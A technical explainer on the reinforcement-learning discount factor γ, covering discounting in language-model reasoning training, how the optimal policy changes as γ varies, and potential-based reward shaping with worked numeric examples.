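As γ approaches 1, the term in (1−γ) becomes too small to outweigh any fixed difference in P. The best policies are then the most accurate ones and, among those, the ones with the shortest successful responses. The proof covers any finite set of policies with a limit on response length. If one policy is only slightly more accurate than another but its responses are much longer, γ has to be very close to 1 for it to be the better policy.

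For responses of up to 786 tokens, the limit in one of the paper's experiments, the proof guarantees only that the error in this approximation is at most about 0.31 at γ = 0.999. That is larger than most accuracy differences a developer would care about, so the proof doesn't show that a given γ is safe for a real model.

They trained four models, each with and without discounting, using an algorithm called GRPO. They discounted only the reward for a correct answer, and only for reasoning tokens. They did not apply discounting to the final answer, the formatting or a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out formatting that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

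| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens without discounting | Tokens with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
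| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter across all the tests, with little change in accuracy on most of them. But for each model and dataset, Ayoub and colleagues reported the discounted run with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy in training was at least as good as without discounting. The results therefore show that some values of γ shorten responses with little loss of accuracy, but they are weak evidence about a γ picked without this check. The discounted runs also generated more responses per question where necessary, to make up for the shorter responses.

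On GSM8K, the two versions of Qwen2.5 7B are equally accurate but one gives shorter responses, so discounting there decided between equally accurate behaviours. Ayoub and colleagues saw the harmful reversal when they lowered γ further with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B. Its responses kept getting shorter, but accuracy could also fall, as expected from the example of the risky shortcut.

GRPO may make the tie-break stronger than the size of the discount suggests. In its usual form, it subtracts the average reward of all responses to the same question and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a model writes two correct responses to a question, one of 200 tokens and one of 250. At γ = 1 their rewards are equal, so neither is reinforced. At γ = 0.9999 the rewards are 0.980 and 0.975, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges this gap until the shorter response is reinforced as strongly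 as a right answer would be over a wrong one.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) got worse results with discounting in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained to write long reasoning from another model's examples. They used one γ for the correctness reward and another for a penalty on repeated text. In the table, the γ for repetition stays at 0.99 and only the γ for correctness changes.

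| γ for correctness | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.999 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

Training at γ = 0.99 made the model less accurate on all four tests. The model also switched between approaches more often, which Yeo and colleagues measured by counting the word "alternatively". They concluded that it was dropping approaches that didn't lead quickly to a correct answer. They suggest that only the tokens shortly before the answer received much reward, so the model undervalued earlier steps that would have helped later. At γ = 0.99, a useful step 500 tokens before the answer gets less than 1% of the reward for a correct answer.

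This looks like an agent refusing a long investment, but a weak learning signal could produce the same result. Ayoub and colleagues calculated one discounted reward for the whole response and applied it to every token. Yeo and colleagues discounted the reward separately for each token according to its distance from the end, so early tokens received almost no learning signal. Their reward also varied with length and punished short wrong answers more than long ones, so discounting changed the weight of punishments as well as rewards. The results from Yeo and colleagues show that a low γ can harm training, but not that the shorter-sighted model was better at maximising its discounted return.

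### Length effects that don't come from γ

Response length can also change because of how the algorithm estimates which tokens helped. A widely used method has a setting called λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, that controls how far back the algorithm spreads credit for the final result. The algorithm multiplies the credit by λ once for each token of distance, just as it does with γ. But λ isn't part of the return, so changing it doesn't change the optimal policy. Yeo and colleagues set λ to 1, which rules it out as the cause of their results.

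*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when γ is 1 and λ is below 1. PPO, the algorithm studied, averages its loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) over all the tokens in a response. With a λ of 0.95, the total credit or blame across those tokens is at most 20 times the size of the final reward, however long the response is. A wrong answer with a reward of −0.5 then adds about 0.1 to the loss if the response has 100 tokens and 0.01 if it has 1,000. This pushes the model to write longer responses when it is wrong and shorter ones when it is right.

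Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it always got wrong, and the loss fell as its responses grew longer. With γ = 1, a wrong answer has a return of −0.5 at any length, so longer responses don't improve the return. If γ were 0.999, the return for a wrong answer would improve from −0.30 at 500 tokens to −0.18 at 1,000. The increase in length alone therefore can't show whether the cause is the training loss or discounting.

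Fatemi and colleagues recommend controlling length by adjusting λ instead of lowering γ, because a γ below 1 adds errors to the value estimates and may make training worse. Unlike γ, however, λ doesn't change which response has the highest return.

### Learned policies and optimal policies

A training run can show that a policy isn't optimal by finding a better one, but it can't confirm that the policy it ends with is optimal. On AMC 2023, for example, Phi-4 answered 61% of questions correctly when trained with discounting and 51% when trained without it, even though training at γ = 1 is meant to maximise accuracy. If the gap isn't chance, undiscounted training missed a more accurate policy. Discounting would then have helped the model learn or generalise, which is different from changing the optimal policy. Ayoub and colleagues leave open whether shorter reasoning generalises better.

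In very simple cases, the optimal policy can be worked out and compared with what the agent does. When Jena and colleagues gave a reward of −0.69 for every action in DoorKey, the optimal policy was to fetch the key, unlock the door and reach the goal as fast as possible. The agents did so only 25% of the time. In RedBlueDoors with the same constant reward, the quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door at once, and the agents' success rate was 0%, as an optimal agent's would be. A low success rate can therefore result from poor optimisation or from a badly chosen reward that the agent has optimised well.

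To show a true reversal, researchers would have to score two policies under two values of γ and find that each has the higher return under a different one. The mountain car experiment comes closest. At γ = 0, the optimal action is the one with the highest predicted reward, so the agent needs no long-term planning to find it. At γ = 1, if the task has no time limit, any policy that stays on a positive circuit has an infinite return and is therefore optimal. Knox and Stone point out that their conclusions at these two values therefore don't depend on which learning algorithm they used. At values in between, a better algorithm might have found a policy with a higher return.

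For language models, the comparison would need each trained model's discounted return at both values of γ. Ayoub et al. and Yeo et al. instead report accuracy, along with average length or signs of how the model reasons. Average length isn't quite enough to calculate the discounted return, which depends on the length of each correct response. A developer who had kept the individual responses could calculate it without further training.

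## How many times can the optimal policy change as γ rises, and when can it not change?

The tasks described so far each have one or two indifference points. Larger tasks can have more, but a finite MDP always has finitely many because the value of each stationary policy is a rational function of γ.

Under a fixed policy, the value of each state is the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the average value of the next state. A task with N states therefore gives N linear equations for N unknown values. Solving them takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so every value comes out as one polynomial in γ divided by another. In Mansour's example, where an agent takes either a 10 or a 5 before a run of penalties, the values of the first state are

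- take the 10: (10 − 11γ)/(1−γ)
- take the 5 every time: (10 − 11γ)/((1−γ)(2−γ)).

The difference between two such ratios is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is zero only where its numerator is zero. Here it simplifies to (10 − 11γ)/(2−γ), so the two policies tie only at γ = 10/11. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so any two policies tie either at every γ or at finitely many values. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give the full argument in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*.

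In a finite task, two policies tie at only finitely many values of γ, unless they tie at all of them. There are also finitely many policies, so the total number of such ties is finite. Policies' values change smoothly with γ, so two policies can swap places only at a tie. The range from 0 to 1 therefore splits into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each.

The optimal value changes gradually with γ, even at an indifference point, where the optimal policy changes abruptly. Feinberg and He prove a limit on how fast the value can change. For example, raising γ from 0.90 to 0.91 changes the optimal value of any state by at most a ninth of the largest absolute optimal value at 0.90. Close to an indifference point, the old and new policies have almost the same discounted return, so choosing the wrong one reduces that return only slightly.

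All this applies to agents that maximise expected return. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, study agents that also care how much the return varies. Such an agent may do best by taking different actions in the same state at different times, even though γ stays the same. They prove that the agent can still act optimally by settling on a fixed policy after finitely many steps.

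### One state at a time

Smallwood (1966), in *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting*, studied these intervals because people often don't know the right discount factor precisely. His theorem, as Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues state it, is that every finite MDP has a finite list of points 0 = a₀ ≤ a₁ ≤ … ≤ a_N < 1 and policies π₀, π₁, …, π_N such that:

- πᵢ is optimal for every γ from aᵢ to aᵢ₊₁, and π_N is optimal for every γ from a_N up to 1.
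- Neighbouring policies πᵢ and πᵢ₊₁ choose different actions in only one state.
- At the point aᵢ₊₁ that they share, πᵢ and πᵢ₊₁ give every state the same value.

The best action can change in two states at the same γ. Suppose a task contains two separate copies of the fork between 0, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 0, 0, 0, …. Both choices change at γ = 1/2, the indifference point of each fork. The theorem covers this case because two of the listed points can be equal. The change at γ = 1/2 is treated as two changes with an interval of zero length between them. The policy for that interval takes the endless stream at one fork and the single reward at the other. It is optimal at exactly γ = 1/2, since any combination of optimal actions makes an optimal policy.

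The theorem also saves computation, because finding where a policy stops being optimal only requires comparing it with the policies that differ from it in one state. With ten states and two actions in each, that means 10 comparisons instead of 1,023.

Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, computed the intervals for a well-known problem from a 1960 book by Ronald Howard. A taxi driver works in three towns. In each town the driver can cruise for passengers or wait at a cab stand, and the choice affects the average reward from the next trip and where it ends.

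| Town | Action | Average reward | Chance of ending in town 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cruise | 8 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 1 | wait | 2.75 | 1/16, 3/4, 3/16 |
| 2 | cruise | 16 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 2 | wait | 15 | 1/16, 7/8, 1/16 |
| 3 | cruise | 7 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| 3 | wait | 4 | 1/8, 3/4, 1/8 |

They found four intervals:

| γ | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.14 | cruise | cruise | cruise |
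| 0.14 to 0.52 | cruise | wait | cruise |
| 0.52 to 0.79 | cruise | wait | wait |
| 0.79 to 1 | wait | wait | wait |

Town 2 has the best-paid trips, and waiting makes the driver more likely to end up there. Waiting lowers the immediate reward by 1 in town 2, 3 in town 3 and 5.25 in town 1, and as γ rises, the best action switches from cruising to waiting in that order. In the long run, a driver who always waits earns about 13.3 per trip, compared with 9.2 for one who always cruises.

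Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues work through an example with four states, s₀ to s₃, and two actions, 0 and 1. Each cell below gives the expected reward, followed by the probabilities of moving to s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃.

| State | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 8; 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 3; 1/16, 3/8, 3/16, 3/8 |
| s₁ | 20; 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 | 15; 1/16, 7/16, 1/16, 7/16 |
| s₂ | 2; 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4; 1/8, 3/8, 1/8, 3/8 |
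| s₃ | 3; 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 40; 1/8, 3/8, 1/8, 3/8 |

At γ = 0 the action with the larger reward is best in each state, which gives the policy (0, 0, 1, 1). In s₁, switching to action 1 loses 5 immediately. In return, it raises the chances of moving to s₁ and s₃ by 7/16 each and lowers the chances of moving to s₀ and s₂ by the same amount. With v₀ to v₃ for the values of the four states, the two actions tie when

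5 = γ × (7/16) × (v₁ + v₃ − v₀ − v₂).

Each value is a ratio of polynomials in γ. Substituting them and simplifying gives 13γ² − 84γ + 20 = 0, whose only root between 0 and 1 is about 0.248. Just above this root, the optimal policy is (0, 1, 1, 1). The same method for s₀ gives 9γ³ − 188γ² − 5536γ + 2560 = 0, which has a root at about 0.456. Above that, (1, 1, 1, 1) is optimal.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues report the same sequence of changes but place them at γ values of about 0.38 and 0.91. These values don't match the rewards and probabilities they print. At γ = 0.38, action 1 in s₁ is already worth 29.7, compared with 26.7 for action 0. Their text once gives the middle policy as (0, 1, 0, 1), but their derivation uses (0, 1, 1, 1). The derivation is right, because in s₂ action 1 has the larger reward and leads more often to the valuable states.

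### Returning to an earlier policy

In the taxi and four-state examples, each state's best action changes at most once as γ rises. But a policy can stop being optimal and become optimal again at a higher γ, as walking to the distant exit did when a bad exit was nearby. Dewanto and Gallagher note that Smallwood had already observed this.

Suppose plan A gives rewards of 4, 0 and 10 on three successive steps, and plan B gives 0, 13 and 0. Plan A is worth 4 + 10γ² and plan B is worth 13γ. They tie when 10γ² − 13γ + 4 = 0, at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8.

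| γ | Plan A | Plan B | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.9 | 3.9 | A |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | either |
| 0.65 | 8.23 | 8.45 | B |
| 0.8 | 10.4 | 10.4 | either |
| 0.9 | 12.1 | 11.7 | A |
| 1 | 14 | 13 | A |

A very impatient agent chooses A for the immediate 4. A moderately patient one chooses B, because the 13 comes soon enough to outweigh the 4 while the 10 is still heavily discounted. A very patient agent chooses A again because its total is higher.

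Investors meet the same problem when they compare projects. Choosing A instead of B means gaining 4 now, losing 13 a step later and gaining 10 a step after that. The internal rate of return of such a stream is the discount rate at which its present value is zero. This stream has two, 25% and 100%, which correspond to γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. A common rule accepts a project if its internal rate of return is above the investor's discount rate. At a discount rate of 50%, the rule gives no clear answer because one internal rate of return is above 50% and the other is below it. A is better only at rates below 25% or above 100%, so choosing it at 50% is a mistake.

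By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have changes of sign, and this limits the number of ties. The stream 4, −13, 10 changes sign twice, so it allows at most two ties. The signs change once in a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, and once in the risky shortcut from the language-model example, so each allows at most one tie. They change twice in the choice between a bad exit nearby and a good one far away, which therefore allows at most two.

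If a task may have any number of states, there is no general limit on how many times the optimal policy can alternate between two policies as γ rises. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any even number of chosen values of γ, one can build a task in which the optimal policy switches between the same two policies at exactly those values. Their method gives, for example, a choice between a single reward of 240 now and the stream 216, 250, −875, 1250, −625. The two options tie at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The stream is better between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, and the single reward is better between 0.4 and 0.6, below 0.2 and above 0.8. Between 0.2 and 0.8, the two options never differ in value by more than 1, so the choice there matters very little.

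A policy can also tie with the optimal one at some γ without overtaking it. In another of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, one action is worth 1 at every γ and another is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², which rises to 1 at γ = 3/4 and then falls. A limit on the number of ties is also a limit on the number of changes, but there may be fewer changes than ties.

### Limits on the number of changes

Turner proves that two policies starting from the same state have equal value at no more than 2|S| − 1 values of γ between 0 and 1, where |S| is the number of states, unless they have equal value at every γ in that range. This slightly improves on Lippman's earlier limit of 2|S| + 1. In Turner's proof, the difference between the two policies' values is a fraction whose numerator is a polynomial in γ of degree at most 2|S|. One of its roots is always γ = 0, because he attaches rewards to states and both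 policies begin in the same state, so at most 2|S| − 1 roots can lie between 0 and 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik's calculation implies a slightly lower limit, and it also covers rewards that depend on actions. Their polynomial has degree 2|S| − 1 and always has a root at γ = 1, so there can be at most 2|S| − 2 ties below 1. The task with the reward of 240 has six states and four ties, which is below the limit of ten.

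The known upper bound for a whole task is much looser, because it adds up the possible ties over every pair of policies and every starting state. For ten states with two actions each, Turner's formula allows almost 100 million changes. He conjectures that the real maximum grows no faster than the square of the number of states, and that the ranking of two policies can reverse at most |S| − 1 times.

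The optimal policy stops changing once γ passes some threshold below 1. This threshold can be very close to 1. For example, an agent choosing between a reward of 0.9999 now and a reward of 1 one step later switches to the later reward when γ rises above 0.9999.

### Environments that allow no change

Some environments rule out any change, whatever the rewards. Turner identifies them for deterministic environments, where each action leads to one definite next state, with rewards that depend only on the state. A change requires a choice between a better reward on the next step and a better future after it. Suppose the agent can move from its starting state to a "quick" state or a "slow" state. For some reward function, the best first move changes with γ exactly when the agent can find two such states that satisfy both of these conditions:

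- From the slow state, the agent can move in one step to some later state that it can't reach in one step from the quick state.
- Either the agent can't move directly from the start to that later state, or it can neither stay in the quick state nor move from there to the slow state.

The later state can be the slow state itself, if the agent can stay there. Three small environments show how the conditions work:

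| Environment | From the start | From X | From Y | From Z | Can the best first move change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X or Y | X or Y | Y | – | no |
| 2 | X or Y | X or Y | Z | Z | yes |
| 3 | X, Y or Z | X or Y | Z | Z | yes |

In environment 1, the agent should go to whichever of X and Y has the larger reward and stay there, so γ makes no difference. In environment 2, the agent can reach Z only through Y. With rewards of 1 in X, 0 in Y and 2 in Z, the agent should stay in X when γ is below 1/2 and go through Y to Z when γ is above 1/2.

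Environment 3 adds a direct route from the start to Z. With the same rewards, the agent goes straight to Z at every γ. The optimal policy can still change with γ under a different reward function. If the reward is 3 at Y, 1 at X and 0 at Z, the agent can collect 3 once or 1 at every step, and the best choice changes at γ = 2/3. Y is now the quick state, and X is both the slow state and the later state.

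Turner concludes that in the vast majority of deterministic environments, at least one reward function makes the optimal policy change as γ rises, since the conditions for this are easy to meet. In environment 2, the best first move changes only if the reward in X lies strictly between those in Y and Z. If the three rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, this happens a third of the time. The other two thirds of reward functions produce no change at any γ, so environment 2 is a counterexample to Turner's conjecture that if any reward function produces a change, almost all of them do.

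### Rewards that allow no change

In other cases, the optimal policy stays the same because of how the rewards are arranged. Turner's cases include:

- Every state has the same reward, so all policies are equally good.
- The environment is deterministic and only one state has a positive reward, while all others have zero. The agent should take the shortest route there, and the shortest route back if it can't stay.
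- The environment is deterministic, and every state that the agent can leave and return to, or stay in, has one reward while all other states have a lower one. The agent should reach a state of the better kind as soon as possible and keep to a loop of them.
- The environment is deterministic, and certain states where the agent can stay have one reward while all other states have a lower one. The agent should go to the nearest of these states and stay.

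The last case depends on the special states having the higher reward. Turner's list also includes the case where they have the lower reward, but the best action can then change. For example, suppose an agent can take a route with a reward of −1 and then rest at 0 forever, or a route with rewards of 0, −1 and −1 before the same rest. The agent can stay in any of the −1 states but has no reason to. The routes are worth −1 and −(γ + γ²), which are equal at γ ≈ 0.618. Below that value, the second route is better because it delays the penalties, even though it has two instead of one.

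Feinberg and He's results give another case where the optimal policy need not change, and this one also covers environments with chance. If the optimal value is equal across all states at one γ, it is equal across all states at every γ. The best reward available on the next step must then be the same in every state, so the agent can always take it, whichever state comes next.

When the optimal policy never changes as γ rises, an agent may not need to plan. Turner proves that in a deterministic environment where every state has a different reward, it is then optimal to always move to the available state with the highest reward. This policy is optimal when γ is close to 0, because the next reward matters most, and it remains optimal as γ rises if the optimal policy never changes.

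Even with a single rewarded state, the optimal policy can change with γ if transitions are random, because the faster route may be less likely to reach that state, as with the risky shortcut. If the faster route succeeds half the time and a certain route takes one step longer, the optimal choice switches from the faster route to the certain one as γ rises past 1/2, as in Turner's example.

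## Why must reward shaping use the agent's own discount factor?

In many tasks, rewards are so rare that an agent learns very slowly. A robot that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a distant goal and nothing before then may wander for thousands of steps with no sign of whether it is doing well. Designers often add extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The agent trains on the original and extra rewards together, but the designer judges it by the original rewards alone. The extra rewards should therefore make good behaviour easier to find without changing which policy is optimal.

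A simple bonus for progress can fail this test. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent ended up riding in circles near its starting point, staying within about 50 metres of the centre of its loop. It had found a positive circuit, like the agents that Knox and Stone trained on people's feedback.

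Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of four cells and a goal at one end. Each move between cells gives a reward of −1, and entering the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move between cells toward the goal, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so going back and forth gains 1 per lap. Without discounting, enough laps are worth more than the goal, but an agent that discounts and starts in the cell next to the goal does better by looping only if γ is above about 0.995.

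### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a kind of shaping that never has this effect. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns each state a number for how promising it is. Every transition from a state s to a next state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the agent's discount factor. Their theorem states that for γ below 1, this potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

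The proof adds up the extra rewards along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. After discounting, the first three extra rewards are

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potentials are bounded and the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. If the starting state has a potential of 7, shaping lowers the return of every policy from that state by 7. The ranking of the policies and the gaps between them stay the same, so a policy that was nearly optimal before shaping is nearly optimal after it.

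The Bellman equation shows why the formula needs γ. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the bracket, gives

V(s) − Φ(s) = max over actions of [ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) ].

In the Bellman equation for the shaped task, the new optimal value is V(s) − Φ(s). The agent multiplies the next state's value by γ, including the −Φ(s′) inside it, so only a bonus term of exactly γΦ(s′) cancels the resulting −γΦ(s′).

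Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the extra reward depends only on the transition and doesn't have the potential-based form, it changes the optimal policy for some transition probabilities and original rewards. This rules out any other form that would be safe in every environment, but a designer who knows more about a particular task may find other safe bonuses. For instance, a bonus equal to the original reward doubles every reward, which never changes the optimal policy. The converse therefore doesn't imply that all useful shaping must be potential-based, though *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that people sometimes read it that way.

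### Shaping with the wrong discount factor

Suppose the shaping formula uses a factor γ′ while the agent discounts by γ. The extra reward then splits into two parts:

γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracketed term is correct shaping, so it has no effect on the optimal policy. The agent also receives (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, a reward proportional to the potential of the state it enters. If the potentials differ between states, no other choice of Φ can express this extra term as correct shaping on every transition. By the converse, the mismatch must then change the optimal policy in some tasks.

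An easy mistake is to reward plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which sets γ′ = 1. For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 is in a state with a potential of 10. It can stay there forever for zero reward, or leave through an exit that gives a reward of 5 and has a potential of 0.

| Reward | Leave now | Stay forever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 5 | 0 | leave |
| Shaping with γ′ = 0.9 | −5 | −10 | leave |
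| Shaping with γ′ = 0.95 | −5 | −5 | either |
| Shaping with γ′ = 1 | −5 | 0 | stay |

Leaving earns 5 from the exit and −10 from shaping, a total of −5, whatever γ′ is. With correct shaping (γ′ = 0.9), each step of staying earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, for a discounted total of −10. Both options lose 10 compared with no shaping, so leaving is still better by 5. With γ′ = 1, each step of staying earns 10 − 10 = 0. That is 1 more per step than with correct shaping, or 10 more in discounted total, so staying is now better by 5.

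This mistake is just as serious when γ is very close to 1. At γ = 0.999, the unwanted reward for staying is only 0.01 per step, but the agent values a constant reward at 1,000 times its per-step amount, so the total is still 10. At any γ below 1, rewarding plain progress makes staying in this state better than taking an exit with a reward below 10.

At γ = 1, plain progress is the correct formula, yet staying would still appear better, at 0 against −5. The theorem needs a further condition in this case, and Klassen lists the assumption that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state, which excludes staying forever. Without discounting, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink with time, so an agent that never ends the episode keeps this term in its return.

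The error can also push an agent away from good states. A designer might tune the shaping for γ = 0.9, then raise the agent's γ to 0.99 without updating the shaping. Each time the agent enters a state with a potential of 10, its shaping reward is then 0.9 too low. If the agent could earn 0.5 per step by staying in that state, or leave and earn nothing, staying should be worth 50 and leaving 0. With the outdated shaping, staying is worth −50 and leaving is worth −10, so the agent leaves.

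Negative potentials have the opposite effect. If a state has a potential of −10 and the designer rewards the undiscounted change in potential, an agent with γ = 0.9 in effect receives a penalty of 1 for every step it stays. It would then take an exit with a reward of −5, even though the original reward for staying is 0.

Programs that store past experience can introduce the same error. If the designer changes γ during training but keeps shaped rewards calculated with the old value, each stored reward contains the unwanted term. Bahrpeyma describes a related problem with potentials that change during training. A theorem by Devlin and Kudenko (2012) allows such changes if the shaping reward for each transition is γ times the new state's potential when the agent arrived, minus the old state's potential when the agent left. If a program later updates only the new state's potential, the terms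 no longer cancel.

Language models often write reward functions that lack this guarantee. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a model write shaping rewards for agents with γ = 0.99, and report that these rewards "do not enforce the discount correction". On a grid with a gap in a wall of lava, agents trained on the model's first attempt succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 64% without shaping. But on a task with a key and a locked door, repeatedly revising the rewards raised success from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute most failures to excessive rewards and to misunderstandings of the task's interface. They didn't test adding the missing γ, so the results show only that shaping without the guarantee can raise or lower success.

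### Rewards for standing still

Even when shaping uses the agent's own γ, the value of γ affects the rewards the agent receives while it learns. An agent that stays in a state s receives γΦ(s) − Φ(s), or −(1−γ)Φ(s), from shaping at each step, which is a small penalty if the potential is positive and a small reward if it is negative.

Designers often set the potential to minus the distance to the goal. At a distance of 10, the shaping rewards are:

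| γ | Step closer | Stand still | Step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.1 | −0.89 |
| 0.95 | 1.45 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.2 |

At γ = 0.9, standing still gives a reward of 1 and a step away from the goal gives 0.1. A step away from the goal, starting at distance d, gives (1−γ)d − γ, which is positive when d is greater than γ/(1−γ). This threshold is 9 steps at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. The three moves are ranked correctly in every row, because a step toward the goal gives γ more than standing still, which gives γ more than a step away. But an agent that has tried only the step away would see a positive reward and might repeat it.

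Ng and colleagues used γ = 1 in their grid experiments, so this problem couldn't arise there. Standing still earned 0 from shaping, and a step away from the goal earned a penalty.

An agent with γ = 0.9 can even collect positive rewards by going in circles. Starting at a distance of 10, it steps away for 0.1 and steps back for 2. The sum is 2.1, so this is a positive circuit. Yet the agent gains nothing overall by repeating it, because every other course of action also earns the same discounted total from shaping in the end:

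| Steps taken | Straight to the goal | Stand still | Keep walking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.52 | 1.90 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.51 | 3.03 |
| 50 | 10 | 9.95 | 9.69 |
| no limit | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The total is always 10, the starting distance. After any even number of steps, an agent that goes back and forth between distances 10 and 11 has earned the same as one that stood still. An agent that walks straight to the goal gets its 10 sooner, along with the original reward for arriving. In the earlier examples with human trainers, an agent that reached the goal lost any further reward from the circuit. Here, it receives as much shaping reward by reaching the goal as it would have by looping forever.

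Bahrpeyma likewise notes that single steps around a loop may earn positive shaping rewards, even though no policy can raise its total by looping. The guarantee applies only to complete returns, so the first few rewards may still lead a learner toward the wrong actions.

Positive potentials can cause the opposite problem by penalising small improvements. Moving from a potential of 10 to 11 at γ = 0.9 earns 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. In general, an improvement earns a negative shaping reward if it is smaller than Φ(s)(1−γ)/γ, so improvements from a higher potential must be larger to avoid a penalty. At γ = 0.99, any improvement above about 0.1 from a potential of 10 earns a positive reward.

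### What happens when an episode ends

The cancellation leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) at the end of an episode of T steps. This term vanishes if the task never ends, but otherwise it can depend on the agent's final state and the number of steps, so it can change the optimal policy.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits, both one step from the start. One exit has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The starting state has a potential of 0. With shaping, the agent's return is 100 + 10γ at the first exit and 1,000γ at the second. The second exit therefore has the higher shaped return whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.101. At γ = 0.9, its shaped return is 900, compared with 109 for the first exit.

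Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero removes the problem. Entering the good exit then earns 100 and entering the other earns 0, as in the original task. When an agent enters a terminal state from a state with a high potential, the shaping reward for that last step is a large penalty that cancels the bonuses the agent earned on the way. Giving no shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had earlier suggested, doesn't work because the leftover term then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state.

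Giving every terminal state the same nonzero potential can still change which behaviour is optimal. If that potential is 10 and γ is 0.9, the leftover term is 9 for a one-step episode and about 1.2 for a 20-step episode, so the agent has a reason to finish early. The leftover term is harmless if all episodes have the same length. It is also harmless if γ = 1 and every policy reaches a terminal state, as in Klassen's row of cells, where the goal has a potential of 9.

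This is consistent with the original theorem for γ below 1. If the agent kept receiving shaping rewards in the absorbing state forever, it would lose (1−γ)Φ(s_T) at each step, and these losses would exactly cancel the leftover term. The problem arises because programs stop at the end of an episode and treat all later rewards as zero.

A time limit counts as an ending too. Grześ recommends a potential of zero for the state in which the episode stops, even if that state keeps its usual potential in other episodes. Some learning algorithms treat a time limit as an interruption and add their own estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards. In that case, the last state should keep its usual potential, because the estimate already contains the −Φ(s_T) needed to cancel it.

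With several agents, a nonzero potential at a terminal state can also create a new Nash equilibrium. Grześ considers a two-agent game whose outcomes give rewards of 10, 9 and −10. No equilibrium of the original game leads to the −10 outcome, because an agent could avoid it by changing its own first move. But if that outcome has a large enough potential, the agents prefer it.

### A living reward as a kind of shaping

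A constant reward at every step is potential-based shaping with the same potential in every state that isn't terminal. Standing still or moving between two such states earns −(1−γ)Φ. To make this equal to a living reward k, the designer needs

Φ = −k/(1−γ).

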